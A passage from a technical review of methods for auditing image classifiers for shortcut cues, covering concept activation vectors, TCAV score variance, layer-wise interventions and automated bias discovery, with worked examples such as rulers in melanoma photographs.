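Removing the filter direction doesn't change the score of the photograph without a ruler, but it moves the score of the photograph with the ruler further from the correct value of 6. Removing the pattern direction makes the two scores equal, as they should be, but lowers both because it also removes the brightness information in the first neuron. Subtracting the ruler's average effect, (1, 0), from only the photograph with the ruler would give exactly 6, but the auditor must know which photographs contain rulers to do that.

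The watermark results support Pahde and colleagues' case for using pattern directions in interventions. Each watermarked example had a clean copy, so the difference of means was the average effect of adding a watermark. In CelebA, the two sets of people differed in many other ways, so the difference of means included those differences too. An auditor who can make paired images should use them to estimate a pattern. Without pairs, a classifier's direction usually does less damage than a pattern direction, but it may leave much of the cue's effect in place.

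Removing any direction can't reverse some effects. SigLIP probes detected noise and blur with F1 scores of 1.00, but removing the SVM's direction recovered none of the lost accuracy. Removing the difference-of-means direction recovered only 4% for noise and 9% for blur. Blur destroys detail in the photograph, and removing the direction that marks an image as blurred doesn't restore that detail.

### Where in the network the edit is made

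An intervention can also fail because it comes too late. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tested this without a CAV. They ran a classifier on an image and on a copy with the cue removed. At one layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy, then let the network finish. If *z* is the score of the class originally predicted, the share of the cue's effect that this undoes is

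*W* = (*z* original − *z* after replacement) / (*z* original − *z* cue removed)

If the malignant score is 4 with a ruler and 1 without one, and the replacement lowers the score from 4 to 1.6, *W* is (4 − 1.6)/(4 − 1), or 0.8. Wang and Lu repeated the test at every layer. *Lock-in* is their term for the point where *W* falls to a low value and stays there.

The experiments used Waterbirds and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, the background and a nearby object are both correlated with the type of car. The table below gives depth as a fraction of the network's total depth, and its last column compares the best correction before lock-in with the best one after it.

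| Dataset and network | Images with lock-in | Median depth | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 | 7.4 points |
| Waterbirds, ViT | 93.1% | 0.57 | 8.6 points |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 | 6.1 points |
| UrbanCars, ViT | 89.4% | 0.62 | 7.0 points |

In 80% to 89% of cases, the difference between the two runs had begun to spread beyond the cue's location before *W* fell. Later layers combine information from different places, so a ruler can affect the prediction through activations elsewhere in the grid. If an auditor replaces only the ruler's patches in a late layer and the prediction doesn't change, the model may still use rulers.

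A vision transformer that classifies from its class token will always show some form of lock-in, because changing the image patches after the last layer can't affect that token. The result is informative because lock-in happened little more than halfway through the network. The percentages don't measure how often models rely on cues, because Wang and Lu kept only images where removing the cue had already lowered the score of the predicted class.

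They used these measurements to build a correction method, *Evidence Reset*, which chooses a layer for each image and reconstructs the activations there as if the cue were absent. It raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 93.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 77.3% on UrbanCars. Using the best single layer for all images instead gave 91.4% and 73.9%. The method needs an outline of the cue in each image, so it does not remove the work of locating cues.

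Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026), in *Representation Is Not Reliance*, compared the representations of models trained with and without a shortcut in the data. They used automated concept discovery to find candidate shortcut patterns in the model trained with the shortcut, then looked for the same patterns in the model trained without it. The patterns were still separable there and still appeared in coherent image regions. They became predictive of the class again when the researchers restored the shortcut in the data.

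A probe could therefore detect the shortcut in both models, and the probe's agreement with the class would depend on the images chosen for the audit. Evidence of reliance came from a separate intervention, in which weakening the patterns in the shortcut-trained model changed how much its predictions depended on them. The patterns could be traced through most layers and faded only at the end, where the network pools information from across the image.

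### Do attribution scores follow known reliance?

Researchers can also test the methods on models whose reliance on a cue they control. Tokas and colleagues first compared their masking method, *Hide and Seek*, with TCAV on CelebA and COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes. They computed reference values by blacking out each concept's region and measuring the change in the prediction. On CelebA, rank correlations with these values were 0.42 to 0.62 for *Hide and Seek* and 0.19 to 0.32 for TCAV. But the comparison favours *Hide and Seek*, because it also works by masking.

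Their shortcut experiment avoids this problem. They trained 11 classifiers, adding a coloured block to a different share of the training images for each, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Each class had its own block colour. They measured a classifier's reliance on the block as its accuracy on clean images minus its accuracy on images with blocks, which becomes more negative as reliance grows.

A classifier that depends on the block should depend less on real concepts, such as hair or glasses. Tokas and colleagues therefore averaged the absolute attribution scores of 26 concepts on CelebA and 103 on COCO-Stuff and correlated the averages with the accuracy gap. A correct method should give a strong positive correlation.

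| Method | CelebA | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| *Hide and Seek* | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| Concept bottleneck, ResNet-18 | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| Concept bottleneck, CLIP | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| Concept bottleneck, SigLIP | 0.66 | −0.63 |

The concept bottleneck methods train a simpler model to imitate the classifier using concepts, then take each concept's importance from the simpler model's weights. Their correlations were negative on COCO-Stuff. On CelebA, the ResNet-18 version gave its largest scores to real concepts when the classifier relied entirely on the blocks. Neither of TCAV's correlations was statistically significant.

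This is good evidence that changes in a model's output track how much it relies on a concept better than the alternatives do, but the test is indirect. It shows that scores for real concepts fall, not that a method would identify the coloured block as the reason. The test may also put TCAV at a disadvantage, because TCAV's usual score counts signs and so need not shrink when a concept loses influence.

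### Evidence that would justify the claim

An auditor who says that a melanoma classifier relies on rulers needs to show that adding or removing a ruler changes the predictions more than a comparable edit does. Suppose pasting rulers into 200 benign photographs changes 30 predictions from "benign" to "malignant", while pasting blank strips of the same size changes 4. The ruler's markings then raise the share of changed predictions by about 13 percentage points. Removing real rulers from other photographs would show whether the model also responds to rulers as they normally appear.

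Editing the representation can show which layer or direction carries the effect, but these edits also need controls. If a direction carries the effect, removing it should bring predictions for photographs with rulers close to those for copies without them, and should have little effect on photographs that never had rulers. Removing random directions should change predictions much less. The method can also be tested on a model trained on data where rulers and diagnosis are unrelated. If it finds equally strong reliance on rulers there, it is probably measuring something else.

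Some characteristics, such as race in a chest X-ray, can't be edited, so the auditor has to combine less direct evidence. The case that the model relies on race is stronger if its predictions still vary with race among patients with the same disease and similar ages, and if its errors change when the link between race and disease changes. Even then, the safest conclusion is that the model relies on race or on something correlated with it.

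A claim that the model ignores rulers also needs an edit test, because a probe that fails to find them may be a bad probe. If pasting rulers into 200 photographs changes no predictions, the auditor can be 95% confident that such rulers would change fewer than about 1.5% of predictions on similar photographs. The auditor can run this test without labelling the rest of the collection.

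## How much do the results depend on the examples, the layer and chance?

Two auditors who test the same model for the same cue can get different results because they used different example images or a different layer. Using more examples reduces random variation, although a TCAV score can stay unstable even when its CAV is stable. More examples don't help if they come from an unsuitable collection, or if two layers produce opposite results.

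### Chance in the negative images

An auditor usually fits a CAV by comparing a fixed set of concept images with negatives picked at random, so each new set of negatives gives a slightly different CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, measure this variation by adding up the variances of the CAV's entries over repeated draws. For the difference of means, the concept images' average is the same in every draw, so only the average of the *N* negatives varies:

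variance of the CAV = *V*/*N*

Here *V* is the total variance of a single negative's representation. Doubling the number of negatives halves the CAV's variance. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that this variance also falls in proportion to 1/*N* for logistic regression and SVMs when *N* is large, under some technical conditions. An image's sensitivity is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, so the variance of the sensitivity falls at the same rate.

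The TCAV score can behave differently because it depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. Suppose a class has 100 images and that, with a perfectly estimated CAV, 80 would have a sensitivity of 1 and 20 a sensitivity of 0. The random negatives add an error with a standard deviation of 5/√*N*. For simplicity, assume that the images within each group always change sign together and that the two groups' errors are independent.

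| Negatives | Standard deviation of a sensitivity | Chance that the 80 images count as positive | Chance that the 20 images count as positive | Standard deviation of the TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.00 | 84% | 50% | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 98% | 50% | 0.16 |
| 400 | 0.25 | over 99.9% | 50% | 0.10 |
| 1,600 | 0.125 | over 99.9% | 50% | 0.10 |

With 400 negatives or more, the score is 1.0 in about half of the draws and 0.8 in the other half. Real images rarely have a sensitivity of exactly zero, so with enough negatives the variance would start falling again. But it would take 40,000 negatives for an image's true sensitivity of 0.05 to be two standard deviations from zero.

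Wenkmann and Garreau tested this on models for images, tables, text, and images combined with text. They varied *N* from 10 to 300, fitted 50 CAVs at each size, and repeated the procedure ten times. They fitted curves of the form *a*/*N* + *b* to the results, where *b* is the variance that would remain with unlimited negatives. For TCAV scores in a ResNet-50, with patterns such as stripes and dots as concepts, the remaining standard deviation was 0.01 to 0.07. For SVM directions in a small network that predicts income from census records, it was 0.23 to 0.31. The remaining variation was therefore small in these image experiments, but it could be larger for a cue with a weak effect, because more images would have sensitivities near zero.

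Adding negative examples also stabilized the SVM directions less than the theory suggests. In the ResNet-50, the fitted variance of the SVM's CAV fell by only about a third when the number of negative examples rose from 10 to 300, while for the difference of means it fell by more than 95%. The SVM's training algorithm may add randomness that more negative examples would not remove.

For a stable direction, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means with as many negatives as the computing budget allows. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the negatives among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of an average of *s* independent runs falls as 1/*s*. In the example above, averaging 25 runs of 400 negatives each would reduce the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.02. They don't give a universal number of negatives, because the variation depends on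 the model, the layer and the settings.

#### Chance in the concept images

The concept images are a sample too. When both sets are random, Schnoor and colleagues show that the variance of the difference of means is

*V*⁺/*n*⁺ + *V*⁻/*n*⁻

where *n*⁺ and *n*⁻ are the numbers of concept images and negatives, and *V*⁺ and *V*⁻ are the variances within each set. If the two variances are equal, an auditor with 50 ruler images who increases the negatives from 50 to 5,000 removes only about half of the total variance. The other half comes from the 50 ruler images. Repeated runs that change only the negatives, as in the original TCAV test, don't reveal it, so the spread of their scores understates the uncertainty.

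### A smooth score instead of a vote

Schnoor and colleagues propose *α-TCAV*, which replaces each image's yes-or-no vote with a number between 0 and 1. For a class with *m* images, the score is

(1/*m*) Σᵢ Φ(αᵢ*S*(*x*ᵢ))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. A sensitivity of zero counts as 0.5, and a large positive one counts as nearly 1. If αᵢ is very large, the result is the ordinary TCAV score. If it is close to zero, every image counts as about 0.5.

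The right αᵢ depends on τᵢ, the standard deviation of image *i*'s sensitivity over repeated draws of the examples. For the difference of means, an auditor can estimate τᵢ from a single set of examples by projecting each example's representation onto the image's gradient. The estimate of τᵢ² is the variance of these projections among the concept images divided by *n*⁺, plus their variance among the negatives divided by *n*⁻.

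Schnoor and colleagues recommend two settings for αᵢ. With αᵢ = 1/τᵢ, an image's value is the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior information about the sensitivity. With αᵢ = 1/(τᵢ√(*s* − 1)), the score has the same expected value as the average of *s* separate TCAV runs that together use the same total number of examples. The table shows both settings for τᵢ = 0.5 and *s* = 5.

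| Sensitivity | Ordinary vote | Probability setting | Setting that matches five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The values in the last column are lower because splitting the examples among five runs pulls the average towards 0.5. Each run has a fifth of the examples, so its sensitivities have a standard deviation √5 times as large. An image whose sensitivity is two standard deviations above zero with all the examples is 0.89 standard deviations above zero in each run. On average, 81% of the runs count it as positive, compared with 98% for a single CAV fitted to all the examples.

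Schnoor and colleagues advise fitting one CAV to all the examples and smoothing the votes, while Wenkmann and Garreau advise averaging several runs. Both groups agree that a single count of signs is unstable when a concept has little effect. Schnoor and colleagues object that the 1/*s* rule leaves out the extra noise in each run when a fixed number of examples is divided among the runs. Under their model, the variance of the smooth score that matches *s* runs is never larger than that of the average of those runs, and is about a third smaller when the concept has no effect.

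The two analyses also divide the examples differently. Wenkmann and Garreau split only the negatives and reuse the concept images, while Schnoor and colleagues split both sets. An auditor with 50 ruler images and thousands of negatives can average several runs without making each one much noisier, but averaging won't remove the error the runs share from using the same 50 images. Fitting one CAV and estimating τᵢ accounts for both sources of error.

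#### What the bird experiments found

Schnoor and colleagues tested the scores on CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species with labelled attributes. They used a ResNet-18 with ten attributes and ten species, and fitted CAVs to 40, 160 or 400 examples. For each combination they redrew the examples 250 times. Ordinary TCAV varied most between draws. The smooth score that matched five runs varied least and stayed close to the average of those runs. Smoothing hardly changed each method's ranking of the attributes, so it matters more for judging uncertainty than for finding the strongest concept.

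The choice of comparison had a larger effect. The researchers computed one reference direction by comparing all birds that had an attribute with all birds that lacked it, and another by making the same comparison within each species and averaging the results, so that the direction would depend less on which species usually have the attribute. The two directions could give considerably different shares of images with positive sensitivity. For some smooth scores, the error measured against the within-species direction rose slightly as the number of examples grew, because the larger samples gave a more precise estimate of a direction that partly reflected species.

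Smoothing has two other limits. If a concept has no effect on an image, the probability setting gives a value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many examples the auditor uses. In the example with 20 such images, smoothing would only reduce the score's standard deviation from 0.10 to about 0.06. Like ordinary TCAV, the smooth score also doesn't show how large a concept's effect is.

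### The choice of concept images

Collecting more images from one source doesn't show whether another source would give the same CAV. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested this with a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They fitted logistic-regression CAVs for 32 concepts twice, once on ADE20k and once on Pascal, two image collections with labelled objects. The table shows five concepts they picked at random. Each AUC was measured on the collection that supplied the probe's examples.

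| Concept | AUC, ADE20k | AUC, Pascal | Cosine similarity of the two CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Box | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Pole | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Bag | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Rock | 0.93 | 0.83 | −0.02 |

Across all 32 concepts, the average similarity was about 0.08, so the two directions were almost perpendicular. In a layer with 512 neurons, like this one, two random directions would usually have a similarity within 0.09 of zero.

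The two-neuron ruler example shows how two accurate probes can differ this much. A ruler raises only the first activation, and the filter (1, −1) cancels the brightness that affects both. A second collection could have constant brightness but a varying colour tint that raises the first activation and lowers the second by the same amount. The filter (1, 1) would cancel the tint and detect rulers perfectly. The two filters are perpendicular, and the model's derivatives along them can have opposite signs. If the malignant score is *x*₁ + 2*x*₂, its derivative is −1 along (1, −1) and 3 along (1, 1), while the real effect of a ruler is 1.

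The difference of means would be (1, 0) in both collections if neither brightness nor tint is related to rulers. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not test the difference of means, so their results don't show whether it would agree better between real collections.

Other explanation methods also gave different results with the two collections. One method predicted the model's output from the objects that people had labelled in each image. For the class "hockey arena", the main concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. With Pascal, "dog" was also one of the main concepts for cornfields. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images mostly show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show whole rooms.

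Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend taking the concept images from a collection that resembles the model's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the model's last layer on each collection to reproduce the original model's predictions. The retrained model matched 76% of those predictions on ADE20k and 64% on Pascal. An auditor of a skin-lesion classifier should therefore prefer real dermoscopic images with rulers to photographs of rulers on desks. Tampering with the concept images can also change the results.

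#### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Some concepts are hard to detect whichever images the auditor uses. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared how well concepts and classes could be detected, using average precision adjusted for how common each one was. The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. In the bird data, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. One method explained the class "bathroom", which scored 43%, with five concepts that all scored lower, from toilet (40%) to screen door (10%).

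They argue that a model is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by first recognising bathtubs if bathtubs are harder to learn than bathrooms, and they advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. The comparison favours the classes, because the networks were trained on them directly, while the concept probes were linear classifiers on a network trained for another task. The advice is still useful to auditors, because a low score from a weak probe is poor evidence that the model ignores the concept.

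### Layers, related concepts and position

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied three more sources of variation. Their synthetic dataset, Elements, has images of four objects that vary in colour, shape and texture. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", so the researchers know which concepts an accurate model needs. They fitted 30 CAVs per concept with different random negatives, and counted a TCAV score as significant if its mean differed from the mean for random CAVs at p < 0.01.

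#### Different layers

A step along a CAV in one layer generally has no exact equivalent in the next. For example, many networks replace negative numbers with zero between layers. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 then raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 changes nothing, so the same step affects different images differently. Nicolson and colleagues prove that a single matching step can exist for all images only if the function between the layers is linear, except for a component that repeats exactly with each step.

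In their experiments, different layers sometimes gave opposite results. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although the probes were more than 93% accurate at both. To measure how often this happens, they computed the share of layers whose TCAV score was above that of random CAVs, and then

agreement = |2 × (share − 0.5)|

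If three of four layers are above, the agreement is |2 × (0.75 − 0.5)|, or 0.5. Agreement averaged 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Complete disagreement was rare, at 5.5% and 2.1% of cases respectively, but agreement was 0.5 or lower in 23% and 14%. An auditor who tests one layer will therefore usually get the majority answer, but can't tell when that layer is the exception.

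#### Related concepts

To test how correlated concepts affect a CAV, Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, red and triangles were unrelated; in the second, only triangles could be red; and in the third, every triangle was red and nothing else was. The cosine similarity between the "red" and "triangle" CAVs rose with each version, and in the third it was nearly as high as the similarity between repeated CAVs for the same concept.

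In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour isn't part of that class's definition. The network correctly classified every test image with a striped triangle, so Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't use red and that the score was misleading. Perfect accuracy is weak evidence for this, because red was a reliable sign of a triangle in these images and the network could have used both. Testing the network on red striped squares, which this version excludes, would help show whether it used red.

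#### Position in the image

If the auditor keeps the whole grid of activations instead of pooling it, a CAV has separate weights for each position. Nicolson and colleagues compute the length of the CAV's weight vector at each position and plot the lengths as a map. When the example images showed stripes only on the left, the map was bright on the left, and the CAV represented stripes on the left rather than stripes in general.

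They also used such directions to test the network. For the class "striped triangles on the left", "stripes on the left" had a high TCAV score, while the score for "stripes on the right" often didn't differ significantly from that of random directions. An auditor could compare rulers at the top and bottom of an image in the same way. Pooling avoids the problem of position but also rules out this test.

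#### The melanoma example

Nicolson and colleagues then applied all three checks to a ResNet-50 trained to detect melanoma in ISIC 2019. They fitted CAVs to 70 images per concept from derm7pt, another dermoscopy collection, which has expert labels for clinical signs. They labelled the rulers, dark corners and dark borders themselves.

Probes detected the artifacts with 80% to 90% accuracy. Probes for clinical signs that used random negatives were only 50% to 65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign raised this to 60% to 75%, but the CAVs for opposite versions of a sign, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often more similar to each other than to any other CAV. Both had been fitted against the same negatives, so they may partly have represented the presence of any visible vessels.

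Despite these problems, the TCAV scores for many clinical signs agreed across layers and matched medical expectations, with irregular features raising the malignant score. This was true even for the least accurate probes, so agreement between layers is not enough to show that a CAV represents its concept.

The ruler probes were accurate, but the ruler had a positive influence on the malignant score at one layer and a negative influence at a later one. The probes' accuracies at the two layers differed by less than one percentage point, so they gave no reason to trust one result over the other. For dark borders, the map showed that the CAV mostly represented borders at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images made the probe more accurate and the TCAV scores significant at more layers, but the map remained uneven.

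### Checks for an audit

No single check catches all of these problems, so an auditor needs several.

| Check | Problem that it catches |
|---|---|
| Measure AUC and average precision on new images from the collection under audit | The layer doesn't encode the cue, or the probe has only memorised its examples |
| Compare the score with scores from CAVs fitted to random images | Any direction would give a similar score |
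| Redraw both the concept images and the negatives | The result depends on which images happened to be in the sample |
| Repeat the analysis with examples from a second source | The direction depends on the backgrounds or other features of one collection |
| Test several layers | The result holds at only one layer |
| Compute cosine similarities with CAVs for related concepts and for the diagnosis | The direction also represents something else |
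| Map the CAV's weights, or flip the example images | The direction represents the cue in only one part of the image |

The auditor should report an interval with each score. Resampling can produce this interval, as it does for an error gap, but the auditor has to resample the concept images, the negatives and the class's images, and refit the CAV each time. For a score that counts signs, the interval may be wide even with many examples.

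Such an interval covers only the chance variation within one set of examples. Suppose the first set of ruler images gives a score of 0.80, with an interval from 0.62 to 0.93, and a second set gives 0.35, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.52. Adding more images from either source would narrow that set's interval, but the two scores would still differ. The auditor should report both scores, because a reader who saw only their average of about 0.58 might conclude that rulers have little effect, when in fact the two sets define different directions.

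### Comparison with agreement between annotators

The usual reliability check for manual labels is to have two people label the same images and measure how often they agree. Refitting a probe with new negatives is a weaker check, because every run reuses the same concept images and any errors in them. A closer equivalent is to have two people collect separate example sets, then fit a probe to each set and compare the images the probes flag.

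Agreement between probes can be misleading because it rises when they make the same mistakes. Suppose 10% of the images contain a ruler, and two probes each flag 80% of those images and 10% of the rest. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 81% of the images, and Cohen's kappa is only 0.31. If they make the same mistakes, kappa is 1, although neither probe is any more accurate. Annotators can share mistakes too, but when they disagree, they can look at the image again and clarify the definition of the cue. When two probes disagree, a person has to decide which one is right.

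People also become less reliable when they have to look for many cues at once. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked online workers which concepts on a list appeared in a photograph. When the list had 8 concepts, the workers found 72% of those present and spent a median of 17 seconds per image. With 32 concepts, they found 57% and spent a median of 46 seconds, or less than 1.5 seconds per concept. An auditor who uses manual labels to check a probe should therefore ask labelers about only a few cues at a time.

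Agreement between annotators measures only how reliable the labels are. A TCAV score has no manual equivalent to check it against, so editing the images is still the best way to test its sign.

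## Can concept methods find a bias nobody has named?

A concept probe can only test for a cue that someone thought to collect examples of. An auditor who fits probes for rulers, hairs and dark corners will learn nothing about a hospital's stamp on the image, however accurate the probes are. Several newer methods generate candidate cues automatically, and they have found biases that nobody had labelled. But each method searches a limited space, and many of its suggestions are wrong. A person must also decide whether a cue the model does use is legitimate.

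### The planted artifacts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't suspect. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. For some networks, they first added an artifact to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

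To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the artifact to images the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the artifact's class. Networks that switched more than 85% of the time counted as relying on the artifact. Those that switched less than 10% of the time for all three artifacts counted as normal.

The researchers then tried TCAV in two situations. In the first, the auditor suspects a particular artifact and fits a CAV to it. The TCAV scores revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur. In the second, the auditor suspects nothing and has CAVs only for medical concepts. The scores for those concepts did not differ significantly between normal networks and networks that relied on an artifact.

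This second result is unsurprising, because TCAV can't score a concept it wasn't given. Reliance on a tag could have shown up only indirectly, by noticeably changing the medical concepts' scores. A non-significant test doesn't prove that this reliance had no effect on those scores, but an auditor who saw a small change would not know that a tag had caused it.

Saliency maps don't require a list of concepts, but they often highlighted the tag even in networks that ignored it, so an auditor could easily raise a false alarm.

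Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some were warned about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
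|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only participants who had both TCAV scores and a warning rejected the shortcut model. But among participants with TCAV scores, the median rating was one point lower for the shortcut model than for the normal one whether or not they were warned. The warning may therefore have made people stricter without making them better at telling the two models apart.

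Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut even when people don't notice that evidence. They trained 100 networks with a planted artifact and 100 without, then trained a classifier to identify which kind of network had produced a single explanation. In tests on unseen networks and simple computer-generated shapes, the classifier was right 71% to 74% of the time with extracted concepts, 72% to 83% with heatmaps and 80% to 89% with influential training images. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

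The explanations therefore did contain useful information, but the classifier learned to recognise it from 70 networks with the same planted artifact and 70 without. An auditor who has one melanoma classifier and does not know what is wrong with it has no such examples. Later methods do not need them because they search for candidate cues directly.

### Working backwards from mistakes

A model that relies on a shortcut tends to make mistakes when the shortcut is missing or misleading. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use these mistakes to find the shortcut. Their method needs a trained model and a set of audit images with class labels, but no labels for cues. For the class "waterbird", it works as follows:

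1. Collect the images that the model calls waterbirds, cut them into patches, and record each patch's activations near the end of the network.
2. Break the activations down into ten concepts.
3. Collect the waterbirds that the model missed (false negatives) and the landbirds that it called waterbirds (false positives).
4. Move each of these images' activations a step in the direction that makes the correct answer more likely.
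5. Count how often the step switches each concept on or off.

Step 2 uses *non-negative matrix factorization*. If each row of a matrix *A* holds one patch's activations, the method looks for two smaller matrices with

*A* ≈ *UW*ᵀ

where each column of *W* is a concept direction and each row of *U* gives the amount of every concept in a patch. No entry may be negative, so concepts can only add to one another. This tends to produce recognisable parts, such as waves or feathers. Step 4 replaces the activations **a** with **a** − *d*∇*L*, where *L* measures how wrong the prediction is and *d* is the size of the step.

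Most waterbirds that a biased model misses are over land. Their bird features are already present, so the correction mainly adds water. Most landbirds that it mistakes for waterbirds are over water, so the correction removes water. The bias score of a concept is

½ × [(share of false negatives with the concept after the step − share before) + (share of false positives with the concept before the step − share after)]

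Suppose the step raises the share of missed waterbirds with a "sea" concept from 10% to 80%, and lowers the share of mistaken landbirds with it from 90% to 30%. The concept's score is ½ × (0.7 + 0.6) = 0.65. If the share with a "feathers" concept rises from 85% to 95% among the waterbirds and falls from 40% to 20% among the landbirds, that concept's score is 0.15. Vitry and colleagues flag concepts that score above 0.55.

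On Waterbirds, the flagged concepts clearly matched the backgrounds. An automatic labeller described their patches with words such as "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" for waterbirds. Removing these concepts from the representation raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random concepts lowered it to 43.7%. On CelebA, with blond hair as the class, removing the flagged concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random removal gave 45.4% on average, but the result varied widely between runs.

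The CelebA concepts corresponded only weakly to perceived gender, the known bias. They seemed to represent things like hair length, lips and eye make-up. Patches are poor at capturing an attribute spread over the whole face, so an auditor would get several pieces of the bias and have to work out what connects them.

The method can raise false alarms on an unbiased model, although Vitry and colleagues conclude that it doesn't invent biases in such models. They trained a network on coloured handwritten digits in which colour had nothing to do with the digit. The method still flagged one or two concepts on average, and removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to between 75.5% and 82.4%. No concept in that network scored above 0.7, so a higher threshold would have prevented the false alarms, but an auditor doesn't know the right threshold in advance.

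The method also depends on which mistakes the model makes. In the ISIC collection where only benign lesions had coloured patches, a patch concept for the class "benign" could not be active in any malignant lesion before the correction. The second half of the score would be zero at best, so the total could never exceed 0.5 or reach the threshold, and the method would miss the strongest correlation in the collection. The method could also flag a legitimate concept. If the model misses many waterbirds because reeds hide their bodies, the correction would add bird features, and the method could then flag a bird concept.

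### Sorting the contents of a dataset

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) looks for bias in the images themselves, so it doesn't depend on a model's mistakes. Choi and Lim train a sparse autoencoder on representations from CLIP, and GPT-4o writes a short description of each feature from the images that activate it most. The method sorts the features for each class into *target* concepts, which are needed to recognise the class, *context* concepts, which are not, and *bias* concepts, which are unusually strong context concepts.

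To separate target from context, the method hides the part of the image where a concept appears, then hides everything else. Let *P* be CLIP's similarity between an image and the class name. For each image, the method computes

necessity = *P*(whole image) / *P*(image without the concept)

sufficiency = *P*(concept alone) / *P*(whole image)

It averages each ratio over the class's images, then averages the two results. Suppose photographs of sea turtles have a similarity of 0.30 to "sea turtle". If hiding the shell lowers it to 0.20 and the shell alone gives 0.27, the shell scores (1.5 + 0.9)/2 = 1.2. If hiding the beach lowers it only to 0.29 and the beach alone gives 0.18, the beach scores about 0.82. Concepts that score well above the class's average are targets, and the rest are context. A context concept counts as a bias if its average activation in the class is at least one standard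 deviation above the average for the class's context concepts.

ConceptScope found that about 75% of ImageNet's photographs of leatherback turtles show a beach and only 15% were taken underwater. It also found that necklaces in the dataset often appear on mannequins and that ice rinks are often in New York City. In a test on datasets with known biases, it had to retrieve ten images containing the right cue. All ten were correct on Waterbirds and CelebA, but two older methods did equally well. On NICO++, a harder collection of objects in different surroundings, 73% to 74% of the retrieved images were correct, compared with 60% to 67% for the best older method.

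The rule for calling a concept a bias compares it with other concepts in the same class, but not with the same concept in other classes. If hairs were prominent in 60% of both benign and malignant lesion photographs, the rule could flag hair as a bias for both diagnoses, even though hair would not help distinguish them. An auditor should compare the concept's frequency across classes before treating it as a possible shortcut.

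ConceptScope also doesn't examine the model under audit. Choi and Lim found that, among images with strong target concepts, 34 ImageNet classifiers were usually less accurate when the bias concepts were weak than when they were strong. But photographs of turtles away from beaches may be harder to classify for other reasons, such as murky water. The result suggests what to test next, but an intervention is needed to show that a particular model relies on the beach.

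### Searching with words

#### A phrase and a boundary

Because CLIP can compare phrases with images, an auditor can search for biases by trying thousands of phrases. *CUBIC* (Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues, 2025) does this for linear classifiers that take CLIP's representation as input. It extracts about 160,000 phrases from a collection of image captions and measures how adding each one to a general description of the images moves that description relative to the classifier's boundary.

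Let **n** be the classifier's weight direction, of length one, pointing towards "waterbird". If **t** is the vector for "bird" and **t**′ the vector for "bird, lake", the score is

**n** · (**t**′ − **t**) / ‖**t**′ − **t**‖

The score is the cosine of the angle between the boundary's perpendicular and the shift caused by the word "lake". Suppose, in two dimensions, that **n** is (1, 0), **t** is (0.6, 0.8) and **t**′ is (0.8, 0.6). The shift is then (0.2, −0.2). The score is about 0.71, so "lake" moves the description towards "waterbird". Real scores are much smaller. Even for classifiers trained on images where every waterbird was over water and every landbird over land, the phrase for a water background scored only 0.13.

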